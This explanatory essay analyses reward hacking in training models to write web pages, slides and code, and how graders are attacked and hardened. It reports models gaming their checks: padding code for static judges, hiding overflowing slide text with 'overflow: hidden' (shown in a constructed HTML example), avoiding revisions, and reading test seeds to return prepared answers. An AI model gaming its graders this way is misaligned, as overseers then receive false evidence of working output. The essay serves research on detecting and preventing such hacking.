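Repeated selection can make a rare fault common. Suppose 2% of a model's trackers are fakes, and a flawed grader always ranks a fake above a working tracker. In a one-off test, the fakes can raise the model's average by at most 2 points out of 100. But if the grader picks the best of four trackers, it picks a fake whenever the four include one, which happens about 8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). If the model is then fine-tuned on the picks and writes fakes at that rate, the share rises to 28%, 73% and 99% over the next three rounds. Real training won't follow these figures exactly, but the share of fakes will move in the same direction.

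A flaw in the grader does harm only if the model writes something that exploits it, but training involves so many attempts that even rare tricks turn up. If the model uses a trick once in a thousand attempts, a run with 80,000 artifacts will contain about 80 examples of it.

### Longer code for static judges

*The Verification Horizon* has the clearest comparison of web graders as rewards. The Qwen Team trained models with two static judges, called visual and hybrid, and with the interactive judge that grades a recording of planned actions. Models trained with the static judges wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

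The team's published prompt for a static judge suggests why longer code might earn a higher grade. According to the prompt, dynamic behaviour can be verified only from the code. For an item such as "the form refuses a negative amount", extra validation code therefore looks like evidence, whether or not it ever runs. Longer code alone doesn't prove hacking, because a better page may need more code. The extra code is suspicious here because it came with lower test scores.

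The team presents the comparison as training curves without stating the size of the differences, and the text doesn't identify the grader behind the test scores. The team says the interactive judge is resistant because its reward is based on runtime behaviour instead of source code. But this judge reads the source code too, so verbose code might still influence it when the recording doesn't cover a requirement.

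The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling, picking the best of four samples to fine-tune an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its Elo rating on QwenWebBench from 1509 to 1545. The human result is more convincing because the interactive judge also grades QwenWebBench, so a model that had learned to score well with that judge would also gain there.

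Neither result shows how much the judge contributed, because the team reports no control model fine-tuned on randomly chosen samples. Another experiment in the same paper shows why a control matters. There, models wrote whole code repositories from specifications, and an agent selected the training examples:

| Training data | Examples | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0 | 11.41 |
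| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the agent | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| Everything that passed basic filters | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Random examples produced 10.2 points of the 12.1-point gain, so the agent's selection added only 1.9. Selection could account for a different share of the web model's gain. The repository examples came from a stronger model, so almost any of them could improve the weaker one. If the web model was trained on its own samples, random ones would probably have helped much less, and the judge would account for more of the gain.

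### Slides that fit the rules

Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 to write presentation slides as HTML pages. *GLM-5* describes a reward with three levels:

1. **Markup.** Rules check what the HTML and CSS declare, such as positions, spacing, colours and type. They also require code that a browser can parse and penalise invented or duplicate images.
2. **Rendered layout.** A rendering service opens the slide and measures its elements, including their width, height and bounding boxes.
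3. **Appearance.** Checks on the rendered slide look for visual faults such as abnormal areas of white space.

During training, the model found ways to satisfy the layout rules without making good slides. It cut off content that was too long, and it manipulated the spacing excessively. A constructed example shows how cutting off content can work:

```html
<div style="width: 1280px; height: 720px; overflow: hidden">
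  <!-- text that needs 1,100 pixels of height -->
</div>
```

The box measures exactly 1,280 by 720 pixels, and nothing sticks out of it. A rule that checks only the box would pass the slide, even though the last 380 pixels of text are invisible. A model could also make the text fit by squeezing the lines together until they overlap.

Zhipu AI changed the renderer to close the loopholes, so that the reward uses values measured from the rendering, but it doesn't list the changes. In the example, a renderer could compare the height of the box with the height of its contents, which browsers report as `clientHeight` (720) and `scrollHeight` (1,100). The same check would wrongly fail a web page with a carousel that hides some pictures on purpose, but a slide rarely has a reason to hide text.

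The share of pages that strictly kept to the 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%, and far fewer pages overflowed. These figures describe the whole training process, which also included supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling. They also can't show that the hacking stopped, because a slide with its text cut off has the right format and doesn't overflow. Showing that would require counts of such slides before and after the repair, which Zhipu AI doesn't give.

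Human judgments are better evidence. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's overall in 67.5% of comparisons, and preferred their layout in 57.5%. But GLM-5 is much larger and was trained differently, so we can't tell how much of the preference is due to the reward.

After reinforcement learning, Zhipu AI reused the same reward functions to select examples for rejection sampling, so a hack that earned a high reward could also have entered the next training set.

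### No reward without a valid screenshot

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write front-end code and revise it. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the code and three screenshots, for example right after loading and one and two seconds later. It returns a visual score *V* between 0 and 1. For an answer of *n* tokens (word fragments), the reward is

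*R* = *V* × *L*(*n*) if every required screenshot is valid, and *R* = 0 otherwise,

where

*L*(*n*) = 1 for *n* < 12,000,

*L*(*n*) = (14,000 − *n*) / 2,000 for 12,000 ≤ *n* ≤ 14,000,

*L*(*n*) = 0 for *n* > 14,000.

An answer of 13,000 tokens therefore earns half its visual score. If the answer includes revisions, *V* is the average over all of them. The length factor is meant to discourage repetition, and it also limits the kind of padding that the Qwen Team saw. A model could still pad a short answer up to 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

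The zero-reward rule prevents the judge from giving credit to code that looks plausible but doesn't render. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% over training. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to both the rule and an instruction in every prompt to write code that a browser can run, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown. In a test on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, the visual reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 21.59 to 24.89 out of 100, and adding the requirement to render raised it to 25.84.

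The rule can't prevent a fake that renders, such as the polished tracker, because nobody clicks Add. The judge might notice the missing logic in the code, but then the reward depends on the judge's reading rather than the rule. For the final evaluation, the team used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This guards against a model that has learned one judge's quirks, but not against a weakness both judges share, such as not seeing any clicks.

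A separate benchmark with unit tests gives a rough check of whether the code works. With the visual reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate fell from 65.00% to 63.25% while its visual scores rose. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, and Llama's pass rate rose from 57.50% to 61.75% under the same reward. The full ReLook method raised both models' pass rates. Visual training therefore doesn't necessarily damage function, though it may raise visual scores without improving function.

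The rule can also penalise good code when the test machine fails. *GLM-5* describes a fairer procedure for training coding agents. The system records why each attempt failed and excludes failures caused by the test environment. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, the system fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts. Otherwise, it discards the group.

ReLook's revisions led to a second form of hacking. ReLook first penalised the model when a revision scored lower than the previous version, and the model learned to revise less often. It then replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores strictly higher than the best version so far, with up to ten attempts. This removes the reason to avoid revising, but each attempt is another chance for a random error by the judge to make a revision look like an improvement. If the original and all ten attempts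 were equally good and only the judge's errors separated their scores, at least one attempt would beat the original 10 times out of 11. Scoring the accepted revision a second time would expose many of these false gains, but ReLook doesn't do this.

Still, the training did produce better pages. Five annotators ran code from the trained and original versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained version was better on 50, worse on 20 and equal on 30.

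### Attack, repair and confirm

Developers can look for a grader's weaknesses before a model in training finds them. They usually search for wrong solutions that pass, repair the check so that those solutions fail, and confirm that correct solutions still pass. The best recent evidence comes from software repair and command-line tasks, so the next two studies are not specific to web artifacts.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined test suites that decide whether a model has repaired a software library. An attacking model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average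 of 57.8%. These figures come from the November 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in June.

The comparison with the reference fix is necessary because an attacker can write a correct solution by accident. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix itself. A developer who treated these as real exploits would have tried to make the tests reject correct work.

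The repairs were even less reliable. Of the new tests that a model wrote to block exploits, 61.9% failed on the reference fix. A model judge reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was, so its assessment was no substitute for running the tests.

Flawed tests have let bad examples into training data. Rajan checked 873 solutions from a set used to train an open coding agent and found that 6.9% were probably wrong even though they had passed the tests. Of 485 solutions checked from a second set, the figure was 5.4%. Models made the final judgments, so these rates are uncertain, and Rajan doesn't claim that the bad examples harmed the trained models. One wrong fix recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. A web grader that enters random expenses should therefore keep its seed where the artifact can't read it.

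Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automate the three steps as a loop. They first move the grader into a separate environment that receives only the files needed for scoring, so that an agent can't edit the tests. An attacking model then reads the grader's code and looks for an exploit, and another model proposes a repair. The loop accepts the repair only after three checks:

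- A reviewer confirms that the repair doesn't weaken the tests or change the task.
- Known correct solutions still pass.
- A model that hasn't seen the grader or a solution can still complete the task.

The attacker then tries again on the repaired version, because blocking one exploit often leaves others open.

On 102 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 initially succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts to cheat. Moving the grader lowered this to 30.1%, and the loop to 12.1%. Honest attempts succeeded 93.1% of the time before and 91.2% after, so the repairs rejected little correct work. A single round of repairs without the three checks lowered the honest rate to 83.0%. However, when Opus 5 could read the hardened grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts.

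A web grader's developer could apply the same steps to the expense tracker. An attacker submits the rehearsed tracker, and the developer repairs the scripted test by drawing the amounts at random. Before accepting the repair, the developer checks that several working trackers still pass, including one that calls its category "Travel" and one that disables the Add button for negative amounts. The attacker might next submit a tracker with a correct total and a chart that never changes.

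The third step is harder for web graders because very different pages can all be correct, so one reference solution isn't enough. No program can prove that a page's appearance is wrong. The developer would need a set of pages that people have already rated, to check that the good ones still score high after each repair. GLM-5's repair to the renderer and ReLook's zero-reward rule both respond to hacking, but neither team reports checking whether good pages lost reward.

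### Whether every fixed grader fails eventually

*The Verification Horizon* makes the stronger claim that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the model it trains becomes more capable. Its argument is that a grader only approximates what the user wants, and a more capable model is better at finding where the two differ. The grader therefore has to develop along with the model.

The team's best evidence comes from software repair, where a monitor searches the record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix, and penalises them. The team updated its list of shortcuts repeatedly during training. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed 28.57% of tasks using a known shortcut and 40.22% without using one. With the monitor, those shares were 0.56% and 60.53%. Without the monitor, passes that used no known shortcut fell sharply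 late in training, while the model continued to pass the tests.

This is good evidence that a fixed, flawed test suite can fail during training. It doesn't show that the updates were necessary, because the team didn't train a comparison model with the monitor's original list. The monitor also defines what counts as a clean pass, so any shortcut missing from its list would count as one and make the result look better than it is.

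The web experiments don't test the claim. They compare different judges, and the team doesn't report updating the interactive judge during training. That judge remained useful throughout its run, which shows that a better grader can last longer but not whether it would eventually fail. The paper leaves developing the grader and model together to future work.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. That rules out a perfect general grader, but it leaves open whether a particular grader can be good enough for the trackers a model actually writes, and whether that grader must get worse as models improve.

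The other two studies help narrow the claim. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4 against the same tests, which supports the idea that a fixed grader becomes less adequate as models get stronger. But Rajan told both models to cheat, and a model in training might never try most of those exploits. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, hardened the grader, which then resisted stronger models fairly well unless they could read its code. So a grader doesn't have to be as capable as the model it grades, but much of its resistance depends on keeping its code secret.

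A fixed grader can also stop being useful without any reward hacking. Once every tracker in a group passes all six functional items, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The developer then needs harder requests or finer criteria, even if every verdict is correct.

The evidence supports retesting a grader whenever the model has improved substantially, but it does not support the claim that every fixed grader must fail. Developers could test that claim directly by training two copies of the same model, one with a fixed grader and one with a grader they update. People would rate pages from both copies at regular intervals without knowing which copy wrote them. The claim would have much better support if the first copy's ratings stalled or fell while its reward continued to rise, and the second copy's ratings kept improving.
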